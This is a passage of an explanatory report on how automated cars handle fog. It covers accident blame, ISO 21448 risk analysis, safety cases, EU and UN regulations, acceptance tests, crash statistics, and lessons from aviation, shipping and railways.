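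Macrae analysed 48 reports and other documents and sorted the sources of risk into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people knew) and cultural. The courts dealt with a much narrower range of these. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### The dispute over the word "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), AI researcher David Krueger objects to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. He thinks "accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable and excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" wrongly suggests that they wanted the harm. He expects most of the danger to come from people who accept a risk to others to benefit themselves. Krueger was writing about AI that could cause human extinction, but his objection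 applies equally to a company that sends cars into fog after finding in its own tests that they miss stopped vehicles.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people readily assign blame for accidents involving a product. For example, they call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that talk of accidents would lead people to ask only for more careful developers and overlook the incentives that discourage care.

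Others who replied understood the word "accident" in different ways. John Wentworth associated it with an obvious risk that nobody had reduced. Olivier Coutu wrote that road-safety specialists are moving away from the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Steven Byrnes replied that a presidential commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame.

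Much of this disagreement disappears if "accident" says only that nobody intended the harm and leaves blame as a separate question. Krueger's warning remains useful, because many readers will hear an excuse in the word whatever definition a writer gives. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests borrowing the finer distinctions of the law, which separate intent, known side effects, recklessness, negligence and pure accident. Three companies whose cars hit a van in fog might then deserve very different judgements:

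- One tested thoroughly in fog and could not reasonably have discovered the problem. This is a pure accident.
- Another never tested in fog, although a competent developer would have done so. This is negligence.
- Another saw its cars miss vans in fog tests and put them on the road anyway, without slowing them down or restricting where they could drive. This is recklessness.

None of the companies wanted the crash, so in all three cases the remedy starts with the car's design and operating limits, but the penalties should differ considerably.

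### Where the line blurs

A car may be unable to tell an attack from bad weather, since both can produce images unlike those in its software's training data. Sahu and colleagues' attack detector checks for inconsistencies between overlapping cameras and between successive images. These checks may help separate some attacks from fog, which usually affects all the cameras and lasts for many images. But the detector has only four labels, one for normal images and one for each simulated attack, with none for weather. An alarm that only detects unfamiliar images would give even less information about the cause.

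When its sensors fail, a car should slow down whether fog or a person is responsible, so it does not always need to identify the cause immediately. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt as one response to an attack. The cause matters more afterwards, when engineers decide whether to improve fog detection or close a security weakness. It can also matter during an attack, because the attacker may want the car to stop and could use a fallback that works well in fog to block a road.

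The distinction between accident and choice is also less clear when a manufacturer knows about a weather risk and accepts it. Suppose three million cars each have a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash in fog each year. The manufacturer should expect about three such crashes a year, with about a 95% chance of at least one, even though it cannot predict who will die or when.

In reply to Byrnes, Krueger wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Taken literally, this would mean that many ordinary road deaths are not accidents, since every large car manufacturer knows that some people will die in its cars. Knowing about a risk is therefore not enough to show that a company acted wrongly. It also matters how large the risk is, what reducing it would require, and whether the people exposed know about it. If lowering the cars' speed in fog would prevent two of the three crashes and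 add a few minutes to each journey, the manufacturer would find it hard to justify leaving the speed unchanged.

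## How engineers reduce and measure the risk that remains

A manufacturer that knows its cars will sometimes crash in fog has to estimate how often, reduce that number where it can, and justify the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all protective measures. For a van hidden by fog, engineers do this work under ISO 21448 rather than the older and better-known ISO 26262.

### Why functional safety misses the fog

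Functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, concerns faults in electronics and software. Engineers begin by asking what would happen if a part malfunctioned. They rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how well the people involved could still avoid harm. The combined ratings determine how strict the design and testing must be. At the strictest level, the usual target is that random hardware faults cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours of operation.

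A car's cameras can meet that target even if the car spends perhaps one hour in every 10,000 in thick fog. Those hours do not count against the target, because the cameras have no fault.

A hardware fault and fog can also combine to cause a failure that neither would cause alone. A lidar with a fading laser may still detect a van in clear air but lose it in thin fog, where a new lidar could still detect it. Possenti and colleagues call such combinations synergistic faults, and an analysis that treats hardware and weather separately can miss them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends using the two standards together.

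### One foggy van, taken through ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which means protection against hazards that arise from a system's limits even when it works as designed. Under the standard, engineers first describe what the car should do and where. Suppose a company wants to run automated cars on motorways at up to 108 km/h, in fog and in clear air. One hazard is that a car fails to brake for a stopped van. The collision could kill people who have no way of avoiding it, so the company has to set an acceptance criterion, a limit on the residual risk.

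Suppose a company sets a limit of one collision with a stopped vehicle in fog per billion kilometres. It estimates from traffic records that a car will come up behind a stopped vehicle in dense fog once every 10 million kilometres. To stay within the limit, the car can hit the stopped vehicle in no more than one in 100 of these encounters.

**Finding the triggering conditions.** A triggering condition is a circumstance in which a limit of the system leads to dangerous behaviour. Here it is fog that cuts visibility to 50 metres, together with a dark van that has no rear lights. This exposes a performance limit, because the sensors cannot detect the van in time. It may also expose a gap in the specification, if the specification sets no maximum speed for that visibility.

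**Sorting the scenarios.** The engineers then sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Dark van, visibility 300 m: the car stops in time | Dark van, visibility 50 m, car at 108 km/h |
| Unknown | Untried conditions that the car would handle | Untried conditions in which the car would crash |

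Engineers try to shrink both boxes on the right. The lower one is harder to shrink because nobody can list what is in it. It might include a low sun behind a fog bank that makes the bank look like open sky, so the car does not slow down. Once an engineer thinks of that case, or a car meets it, the case moves to the upper row.

The company could modify the design by making the car slow to 72 km/h when visibility is 50 metres, adding a radar, or keeping the car off the road in fog that thick. After each change, engineers have to look for new hazards. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines a remotely driven vehicle that brakes suddenly when it loses its connection. Its simulation shows that the chance of a rear-end collision is not negligible, and it argues that the specification itself is flawed if the fallback cannot deal safely with foreseeable situations. The same argument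 applies to a car that responds to fog by stopping in a motorway lane.

Engineers can test a known scenario by repeatedly driving the car at a dark van in artificial fog on a proving ground. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 straight successes show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. If one run fails, engineers need about 475 runs in total to show the same thing. The calculation holds only if the trials resemble the fogs and vans that the cars will meet, so 300 runs at one van in one glycerine fog provide little evidence about the failure rate on real roads.

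To validate a car against unknown scenarios, the company drives it on real foggy roads and generates scenarios in simulation, looking for hazards it has not predicted. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that creates layouts for a simulator and flags any in which the navigation software breaches its safety limits. Each flagged layout is a repeatable example of a previously unknown hazardous scenario. But the triggering conditions are spatial, such as clutter and narrow passages. Finding new fog hazards this way would also require the simulator to reproduce what fog does to light, which existing fog simulations do imperfectly.

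After release, the company has to keep checking whether its assumptions were right. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) says these checks should cover the accuracy of the risk estimate made at release. Suppose the fleet meets a stopped vehicle in dense fog every 2 million kilometres instead of the assumed 10 million. Even if the cars perform as they did in the tests, they could crash once every 200 million kilometres, five times the accepted rate.

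### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what such a case should address for automated vehicles. It prescribes no particular test and no pass mark. The manufacturer makes a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. For the motorway cars, the claim that fog poses no unreasonable risk might rest on four others:

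1. The car recognises that visibility has fallen, and does so soon enough to slow down.
2. It then keeps to a speed from which it can stop within its detection range.
3. If it cannot continue, it stops where other traffic is unlikely to hit it.
4. The company would notice from fleet data if any of these claims were false.

Setting out the argument shows where it is weak. A car that doesn't recognise fog won't slow down for it, so even excellent braking tests for the second claim do little to show that the car is safe unless the first claim also holds. For the fourth claim, UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim is wrong. One might be how often a car first detects a stationary vehicle at less than its stopping distance. Engineers can use such an indicator to spot a problem before anyone has crashed.

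Engineers have to judge how finely to divide the claims. *When and How Severely* (2026) studied how AI driving models behave under sensor noise and found that a single noise limit was too cautious in four of six driving scenarios. It proposes a separate limit for each scenario. It also proposes a cap on the share of severe failures, because two disturbances can cause the same average error while one causes far more dangerous errors. In fog, a quiet street and a motorway would then have different visibility limits.

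The main objection to safety cases is that the company seeking approval writes the argument and selects the evidence. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was riddled with errors, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. To counter such problems, UL 4600 calls for independent assessment and for developers to look for evidence against their own claims, but assessors still depend largely on data that the developer supplies.

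### What the rules ask about weather

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers cars without a driver, separates functional safety from "operational safety". Operational safety concerns hazards that arise without a system fault, and the regulation lists fog, rain and sunlight among their causes. A car must be able to recognise fog and mist as conditions of its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive. It must also respond when it has left that domain and anticipate leaving it. The manufacturer sets the limits of the domain, so the regulation contains no minimum visibility.

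When the car reaches the boundary, it must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 108 km/h that takes at least 112 metres, which is one reason anticipation matters. The car may brake harder to avoid an obstacle, but only if it has detected the obstacle.

Some European requirements apply whatever the weather. If another vehicle cuts in while the car is closing on it at 60 km/h, the car must avoid a collision whenever at least 1.64 seconds remain before impact, a gap of about 27 metres. This requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. A manufacturer that includes dense fog in the car's domain must therefore show that the car's sensors work at that distance in such fog.

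The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment from March 2026, did not change these fog provisions. It prepares the way for lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle, but only for automated valet parking at no more than 30 km/h.

The UN Regulation for driverless cars is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. In June 2026 the UN forum adopted it together with a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States and China can turn into national rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative had already described more detailed national rules based on the draft. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties: an audited safety management system, proof that the car poses no unreasonable risk,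 and monitoring after release. The car must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of the global regulation, explains that the regulation relies on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. A company that wants its cars to drive in fog would therefore have to argue that they can do so safely, and an authority would have to judge the argument.

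The UN Regulation was adopted in June but cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News expected that step to take about a month, but under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. The draft, provisionally numbered 185, fails if more than a fifth of them do. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the two texts the beginning of a regulatory framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

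Britain is still writing its safety rules for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which the government will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) lists ten draft principles, including one that vehicles should adapt their driving to road and weather conditions. The consultation ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

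The Act sets two aims for these principles. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better with them than without them. A company that keeps its cars off the road in fog may meet the first aim without contributing to the second.

### Three tests for an acceptable risk

Engineers commonly use one of three tests to decide whether a remaining risk is acceptable. British safety law requires many risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so a company must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. French railways developed the rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. For automated cars, regulators and companies most often ask whether the car is safer than a human driver.

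Suppose an automated fleet drives 50 million kilometres a year in fog and has three serious crashes a year, a rate of six per 100 million kilometres. On the same roads in the same fog, average human drivers have ten per 100 million kilometres, careful and competent drivers have five, and an older automated fleet has four. Slowing down further in fog would halve the new fleet's rate to three.

| Test | Rate to compare with | Verdict on a rate of 6 |
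|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average human driver | 10 | accept |
| At least as safe as a careful and competent driver | 5 | reject |
| No worse than the existing automated fleet | 4 | reject |
| As low as reasonably practicable | depends on the cost of doing better | reject until the fleet slows down |

The last step is to compare each safety measure's cost with its benefit. Slowing the cars down would prevent 1.5 serious crashes a year. If preventing one is worth £2 million, the benefit is £3 million a year, and if the longer journeys cost £2 million a year, the company has to slow the cars down. An extra sensor that cost £60 million a year and prevented one more crash a year would cost 30 times its benefit, so the company could reasonably leave it out.

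A fleet can also pass every comparison but fail the cost test. If its rate were two, it would be safer than careful drivers and the older fleet, but it would still have to adopt a cheap software change that lowered the rate to one. The cost test is therefore the most demanding for a company that is already doing well. Its weakness is that it depends on cost estimates that the company itself usually supplies.

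Whether a new robotaxi fleet is safer than the existing system depends on which system the regulator chooses for the comparison. A fleet that drives in fog is worse than existing robotaxis that stay parked in fog, because the parked cars have no crashes in fog. But the new fleet may be an improvement on city transport as a whole, which on a foggy morning includes robotaxi passengers who drive their own cars instead.

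A car can meet an average safety limit and still be much more dangerous in fog. The European regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, across comparable services and situations. Suppose a car causes half a death per 10 million hours in clear air and spends 0.5% of its time in fog. It could cause about 100 deaths per 10 million hours in fog, 200 times its clear-air rate, and still meet the limit on average. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an "overall" level but compares it with manual driving in comparable "situations", so a strict regulator could demand a separate figure for fog. Passengers who travel mainly on foggy mornings would have good reason to want one, because the average would understate their risk.

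### How safely people drive in fog

The US Federal Highway Administration counted an average of 25,451 crashes a year in fog between 2007 and 2016. These crashes injured 8,902 people a year and killed 464, about 1.3% of all US road deaths. About 18 people died for every 1,000 crashes in fog, compared with about six for every 1,000 crashes overall. If we assume for illustration that 0.5% of driving was in fog, the death rate per mile in fog would have been more than two and a half times the overall rate.

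These figures cover crashes that happened in fog, whether or not the fog caused them. Police reports rarely record visibility, so the figures combine crashes in thin mist with crashes in fog so thick that a driver can barely see the bonnet.

Part of the risk comes from the speeds that drivers choose. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998) found in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops* that people in a driving simulator drove faster as the scene became foggier, apparently because low contrast made them feel slower. But the simulator reduced contrast equally at all distances, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. When Pretto and colleagues (2012) reproduced this difference in *Foggy perception slows us down*, drivers slowed from an average of 85.1 km/h in clear conditions to 70.9 km/h in severe fog.

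Slowing down by that much may not be enough. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and the braking assumed earlier, it cuts the stopping distance from 91 metres to 68, which is still too long if the driver can see only 50 metres ahead. In another simulator study, Broughton, Switzer and Scott (2007) found that some drivers in fog stayed close enough to see the car in front, which left them too little room to stop. The habit is understandable, because following that car's lights makes it easier to stay on the road.

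An automated car that obeyed the stopping-distance rule could be safer in fog than the average driver without seeing any better, because the average includes people who drive too fast for the visibility. That also makes the average a lenient standard. A careful driver who can see 50 metres keeps to about 58 km/h, and comparing the car with that driver is a much better test of whether it drives well.

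### Why test miles cannot settle the question

The most direct way to compare cars with people is to count deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. If people die at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of no deaths in m miles is exp(−λm). For a fleet without any deaths to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than λ, this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives:

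m = ln 20/λ ≈ 3/λ

Kalra and Paddock used a year in which American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

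The fleet would cover most of those miles in good weather. If 0.5% of its driving is in fog, it would have to drive 55 billion miles to cover 275 million in fog. That would take the same 100 cars 2,500 years, or 10,000 cars 25 years. By then the company would have replaced its sensors and software many times, and much of the evidence would be about versions no longer in use.

The 55 billion figure assumes that the human death rate is the same in fog as in other weather. The official count suggests that it is higher in fog, so the fleet would need fewer miles to show that it matches human drivers. Between 2007 and 2016, Americans drove roughly 3 trillion miles a year and 464 people a year died in fog, or one for every 6.5 billion miles driven in all weathers. Tripling that distance gives about 19 billion miles instead of 55 billion. This result doesn't depend on the share of driving done in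 fog, provided that the fleet meets fog as often as human drivers do. If fog is rarer than assumed, the fleet drives fewer miles in it, but the human death rate over those miles is correspondingly higher.

Both figures are also valid only if deaths occur independently. One pile-up in fog can kill several people, so the evidence would be weaker than it appears from the totals.

Counting less serious crashes reduces the mileage needed. With 25,451 crashes in fog a year, the same method requires about 350 million miles, which a large fleet could drive. But a car that rarely has minor collisions in fog may still be unable to detect a stopped van at motorway speed. In the staged trials described earlier, three hundred encounters with a van take days instead of centuries, but to turn the results into a crash rate, engineers must estimate how often cars meet stopped vans in fog. The two kinds of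 evidence have different weaknesses, so engineers have good reason to collect both.

### What robotaxi crash studies can show

Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with human driving in the same cities. The Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death. The comparison adjusted for factors such as location and road type but not for weather, and the human figures included hours when Waymo had suspended its service.

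Pauses in bad weather probably explain little of the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Suppose 5% of human driving takes place in weather that would stop the robotaxis, and people crash twice as often in it. Including driving in that weather raises the human crash rate by 5%. Excluding it from the human figures would reduce Waymo's advantage from 85% to about 84%.

At the national average, human drivers would have about half a reported crash in fog over 56.7 million miles. If Waymo's cars were as likely to crash in fog as people are, there would still be a 62% chance of no such crash over that distance, and an 18% chance over 200 million miles. If the fleet also stays parked in the thickest fog, its record will be the same whether or not its cars could have handled that fog.

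The form American companies use to report automated-vehicle crashes to NHTSA has a box for fog or smoke, but as with the Tesla crashes, researchers can't calculate a crash rate without also knowing the mileage driven in fog. If companies published their mileage by measured visibility, and the hours when they suspended service because of the weather, researchers could compare robotaxis with human drivers in the same fog.

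## How aviation, shipping and railways operate in fog

Airliners land, and trains run at full speed, in fog so thick that a motorist would not see a stopped van in time to brake. They can do this mainly because airports and railways provide them with their position and keep other traffic out of their way, rather than because they carry better sensors. Ships get less of this help and rely more on radar and on slowing down.

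### Landing without seeing the runway

An aircraft landing in fog usually follows an instrument landing system (ILS), a pair of radio beams from transmitters near the runway. One beam marks the runway's centre line and the other the correct angle of descent. The beams have wavelengths of roughly one to three metres, so fog has almost no effect on them.

The pilot or autopilot follows the beams down to the decision height. If the pilot can't see enough of the lights or the runway by then, the aircraft must go around, climbing away to try again or land elsewhere. At a typical airliner's speed, a decision height of 60 metres leaves about 16 seconds before touchdown, and 30 metres leaves about eight.

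A second limit applies to the runway visual range (RVR), the distance at which a pilot on the centre line can see the runway's markings or lights. It is often longer than the meteorologists' visibility, because lights show farther through fog than dark objects do. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, defines three categories of approach:

| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
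|---|---|---|
| I | 60 m (200 ft) or higher | at least 550 m |
| II | below 60 m, but at least 30 m (100 ft) | at least 300 m |
| III | below 30 m, or none | below 300 m, or no limit |

A flight can use a category only if the aircraft, the airport and the crew all qualify for it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Easy Access Rules for All-Weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) lists what the aircraft needs. For a decision height between 15 and 30 metres, it needs two ILS receivers, a radio altimeter to measure its height, and either an automatic landing system or a head-up display that guides the pilot to the runway. The automatic system may be fail-passive, meaning that a failure leaves the aircraft steady and on course but the pilot has to take over. Below 15 metres, the system must be fail-operational, meaning that it can complete the landing after a failure. One typical design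 has three autopilots, so two can still check each other if the third fails.

The airport's equipment has to meet a matching standard, so even an equipped airliner with a trained crew can't make a category III landing at an airport equipped only for category I. For landings with no decision height, the chance of false guidance from the ILS must be no more than one in two billion. The airport also needs suitable lights, instruments that measure the runway visual range, and procedures that keep vehicles and other aircraft away from the ILS beams. The crew need training and approval for the category of landing.

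### The failure-rate target

EASA accepts an average chance of one in a million that an automatic landing will touch down less than 60 metres beyond the start of the runway. It accepts the same chance of landing too far along the runway, or with a wheel more than 21 metres from the centre line of a runway 45 metres wide.

How often an automatic landing system is allowed to fail depends on what the pilot can still do when it fails. A fail-passive system is allowed to lose its ability to land the aircraft after passing the decision height in one of every 1,000 approaches, because the pilot can land by hand or go around. Total loss of a fail-operational system in the last part of the approach must be "extremely remote", which in European certification practice means at most about once in ten million flight hours.

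Fail-passive systems and driver assistance both rely on a human who is watching. But EASA requires a fail-passive system to detect and neutralise any failure that is not extremely remote before it significantly affects the aircraft's path. With Tesla, NHTSA is concerned that the driver may learn of the problem too late or not at all.

Manufacturers typically make about 100 test landings. By the calculation used earlier for road tests, they would need about three million successful landings to demonstrate a rate of one in a million directly. So they use the test landings to check a simulation, which covers many more combinations of wind, aircraft weight and ILS error. Engineers can rely on this simulation more than on one of a camera in fog, because the automatic landing system does not have to recognise anything through the fog.

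EASA also doesn't let manufacturers average the risk in fog over all approaches. Category III approaches must be at least as safe as approaches with a decision height of 60 metres or more, and a manufacturer can't reduce the calculated failure rate because few approaches are category III. The car in the earlier example, which met an average safety limit despite being far more dangerous in fog, would fail such a test.

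### The collision at Milan Linate

At 08:10 on 8 October 2001, a Scandinavian Airlines MD-87 taking off from Milan's Linate airport hit a Cessna business jet that had taxied onto the runway. The crash killed all 110 people on the airliner, all four on the Cessna and four more in a baggage building that the airliner then struck. The *Final Report* (2004) by ANSV, Italy's air-accident investigation agency, reconstructs the accident.

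Visibility was between 50 and 100 metres, and the runway visual range was about 200 metres. The Cessna's pilots were qualified only for category I landings, which require a range of at least 550 metres. They had nevertheless landed at Linate just over an hour earlier, when the range was between 175 and 225 metres. Controllers had told them the figures, asked whether they intended to make an approach and cleared them to land. The three-part system of aircraft, airport and crew had therefore failed before the Cessna's next flight.

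The ground controller told the Cessna to taxi north on taxiway R5, which led around the end of the runway. The pilots took the wrong branch where the yellow guide line divided, and entered R6, which led onto the runway. At 08:08 one of them reported they were approaching "Sierra 4", a marking on R6 that ANSV describes as unofficial. The controller asked for their position, told them to hold, and less than a minute later cleared them to continue to the main apron, as if they were on R5.

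The Cessna crossed a painted stop marking and a lit bar of red lights, then followed green lights onto the runway. Another controller, on a different radio frequency, had cleared the MD-87 for take-off. The airliner was travelling at 270 km/h when the two collided. Its pilots probably glimpsed the Cessna about half a second earlier, from less than 40 metres away.

In the hour before the crash, the controllers had handled 24 aircraft with no equipment to check their positions on the ground. The ground radar had not worked since November 1999, according to *Air safety checks* (Ferri and Podestà, 2001), a written question from two members of the European Parliament. A replacement had been approved in March 1995 but was still unfinished, according to the encyclopedia article *2001 Linate Airport runway collision*.

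The collision happened two minutes after the pilot mentioned Sierra 4. With a working radar, the controllers might have noticed in that time that the Cessna was on the wrong taxiway, though someone would still have had to look at the screen and recognise the danger.

ANSV called the Cessna's entry onto the runway the immediate cause, but it also found that the system at Linate was "not geared to trap" errors (quoted in Flight Safety Foundation, 2004). Kaminski-Morrow and Learmount wrote in Flight International that the airport had no safety management system, operations manual or procedure for reporting incidents, and that its controllers received no recurrent training.

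Linate began using a new ground radar within months. ANSV issued six safety recommendations in July 2002 and twelve more with its final report. In 2003, European aviation organisations published a plan to prevent aircraft and vehicles from entering runways by mistake, though it was not a response to Linate alone. They told pilots never to cross a lit red stop bar and called for local runway safety teams at airports. Italian law bars ANSV from assigning blame, but the courts convicted a controller and several officials.

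In this accident, the Cessna's pilots were steering by sight, and the controllers relied on pilots' reports of their positions. The landing equipment was not the cause. Drivers on a foggy road also steer by sight, but they have no controllers.

### How ships use speed and radar

At sea, the main rules for fog are in the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, which date from 1972. Rule 6 requires every vessel to travel at a safe speed at all times, so that it can take effective action to avoid a collision and stop within a distance suited to the conditions. The rule lists factors that the crew must consider, including visibility, traffic, and how quickly the ship can stop and turn, but it gives no numerical limit. Crews with radar must also allow for the radar's limits, such as the chance that it will not detect small boats or ice in time.

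The same list mentions that radar can help a crew assess visibility. If the lookout first sees a ship when the radar shows it 800 metres away, visibility is probably about 800 metres. A car with radar could check its cameras' range in the same way.

Rule 19 applies to ships in or near fog that can't see one another. In clear weather, one ship usually has to give way while the other holds its course. In fog, neither has priority, because neither crew can assume that the other has noticed them. Power-driven ships must have their engines ready to manoeuvre immediately. If a crew detects another ship by radar alone, they must work out whether there is a risk of collision and, if so, act in ample time. They should avoid turning left for a ship ahead unless they are overtaking it. If a crew hears a fog signal apparently from ahead, they must slow to the lowest speed at which they can still steer,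 or stop if necessary, unless they have ruled out a risk of collision.

Radar can make a crew too confident. On 25 July 1956, the passenger liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* collided off Nantucket, Massachusetts, killing 51 people. The *Andrea Doria* was travelling at about 22 knots (40 km/h) in fog. Each crew had detected the other ship by radar from many kilometres away, but the crews expected to pass on different sides, and their last turns brought the ships together.

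A small error in a radar bearing can cause such a misunderstanding. Two ships approaching each other at 20 knots each from 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) apart will meet in 15 minutes. At that distance, an error of one degree in the bearing shifts the other ship's apparent position sideways by about 320 metres, which may be enough to put it on the wrong side. Repeated measurements would show its real path, but the crew have to make and interpret them correctly. Rule 7 of the regulations now warns against assumptions based on "scanty radar information". The same caution applies to a car whose radar shows a clear lane in fog.

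Some ports add stricter limits. After the container ship *Cosco Busan* hit a bridge in San Francisco Bay in fog in 2007, the local harbour safety committee advised large ships not to pass through certain difficult areas when visibility was below half a nautical mile (926 metres). A fixed visibility limit is easier to apply than a general duty to travel at a safe speed.

### How railways guarantee a clear track

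A train travelling at 200 km/h and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 2.2 kilometres to stop. Drivers can rarely see that far even in clear weather, so railways divide their lines into sections called blocks and normally allow only one train into a block at a time.

Many railways detect trains with a track circuit, which sends a small electric current along the rails of each section of track. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the current no longer reaches a relay at the far end and the signal behind the train turns red. A power cut or a broken wire also stops the current, so the signal turns red even though there is no train. A self-driving car often has the opposite default, because it may treat a lane as free when its sensors detect nothing there.

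Under block signalling, drivers still had to see the signals. On 4 December 1957, near Lewisham in London, a train driver missed two caution signals in dense fog and ran into a stationary train. Ninety people died. The official inquiry concluded that an automatic warning system would have prevented the collision. This system sounds a horn in the cab when the train approaches a caution signal and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. But a driver can still acknowledge the horn out of habit and carry on too fast.

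Automatic train protection deals with this weakness by checking the train's speed. In the European Train Control System, the train receives a movement authority, the distance it may travel along track that the signalling system has reserved for it. An on-board computer calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop within that distance, and applies the brakes if the driver goes faster. With one kilometre left and the braking rate above, the limit is about 135 km/h. This is essentially the stopping-distance rule for cars, except that the reserved track replaces the sensors' detection range, so fog does not change the limit.

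The reservation protects the train only from other trains. A fallen tree or a car stuck on a level crossing does not normally appear in the signalling system, so railways also need fences, barriers and inspections.

### What roads could copy

| | Who may enter | What replaces sight | What happens in thick fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | aircraft with a controller's clearance | radio beams, controllers, ground radar | larger gaps between aircraft, diversions, cancellations |
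| Shipping | almost any vessel in open water | radar and sound signals | lower speeds, restrictions in some ports |
| Railways | trains with authority for that track | train detection and automatic protection | little change where signals appear in the cab |
| Roads | almost anyone | the car's own sensors, if any | drivers and companies decide, with occasional closures |

Measured limits are the easiest aviation practice to copy. California's permits for automated cars use phrases such as "heavy fog", while a pilot receives a runway visual range in metres and has to compare it with a minimum. A regulator could similarly set a minimum visibility for an automated driving system, but someone would then have to measure visibility along the road.

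Some motorways already do this. In December 1990, 99 vehicles collided in fog on Interstate 75 near Calhoun, Tennessee, and 12 people died. The state then installed visibility sensors, signs that can lower the speed limit, and gates that can close the entry ramps. It closes the road when visibility falls below about 73 metres. The earlier formula gives an attentive driver a safe speed of about 74 km/h at that visibility, but the state has to allow for drivers who go faster or pay less attention. Crashes in fog became much rarer after the system opened, though some improvement was likely anyway because the state built it where a disaster had just happened.

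Roadside sensors can miss small fog banks. If they stand 2 kilometres apart, a bank 300 metres long in a random position has a 15% chance of covering one. Engineers can detect more fog by putting sensors in river valleys and other places where it often forms, and passing cars could report fog between the sensors. An automated car could also receive a lower speed limit by radio and obey it at once, whereas a human driver may ignore a sign.

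Roads can also have something like the ground radar that Linate lacked. On English motorways without a permanent hard shoulder, National Highways, the company that runs them, uses roadside radar to find stopped vehicles so that operators can close the lane. If detection takes 20 seconds, a car travelling at 108 km/h covers 600 metres before the stopped vehicle is detected. The radar may not help the first car to approach a van that has just stopped, but it can protect the traffic farther back.

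Roads could not copy the railways' separation of traffic without losing most of their capacity. If only one car at a time could enter each 500-metre block of a motorway lane, a car travelling at 72 km/h would take 25 seconds to pass through, so the lane could carry at most 144 cars an hour. An ordinary motorway lane can carry around 2,000. Shorter gaps that moved with the cars would waste less space, but the system could guarantee a clear lane only if it knew the position of everything on the road, including vans without transmitters, pedestrians and deer.

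Controlling access is more realistic on motorways than elsewhere, because they have few entrances and already exclude pedestrians. But motorways make up less than 1% of Britain's road length. Equipping every country lane with sensors and barriers would cost far too much, and people need those lanes to reach their homes.

Closing a road also differs from cancelling a flight because many drivers leave a closed motorway for smaller roads in the same fog, whereas an airline's passengers usually wait or travel another way. The smaller roads may have oncoming traffic and no warning signs. A robotaxi company can stop its own cars from taking that detour, but it cannot stop other drivers.
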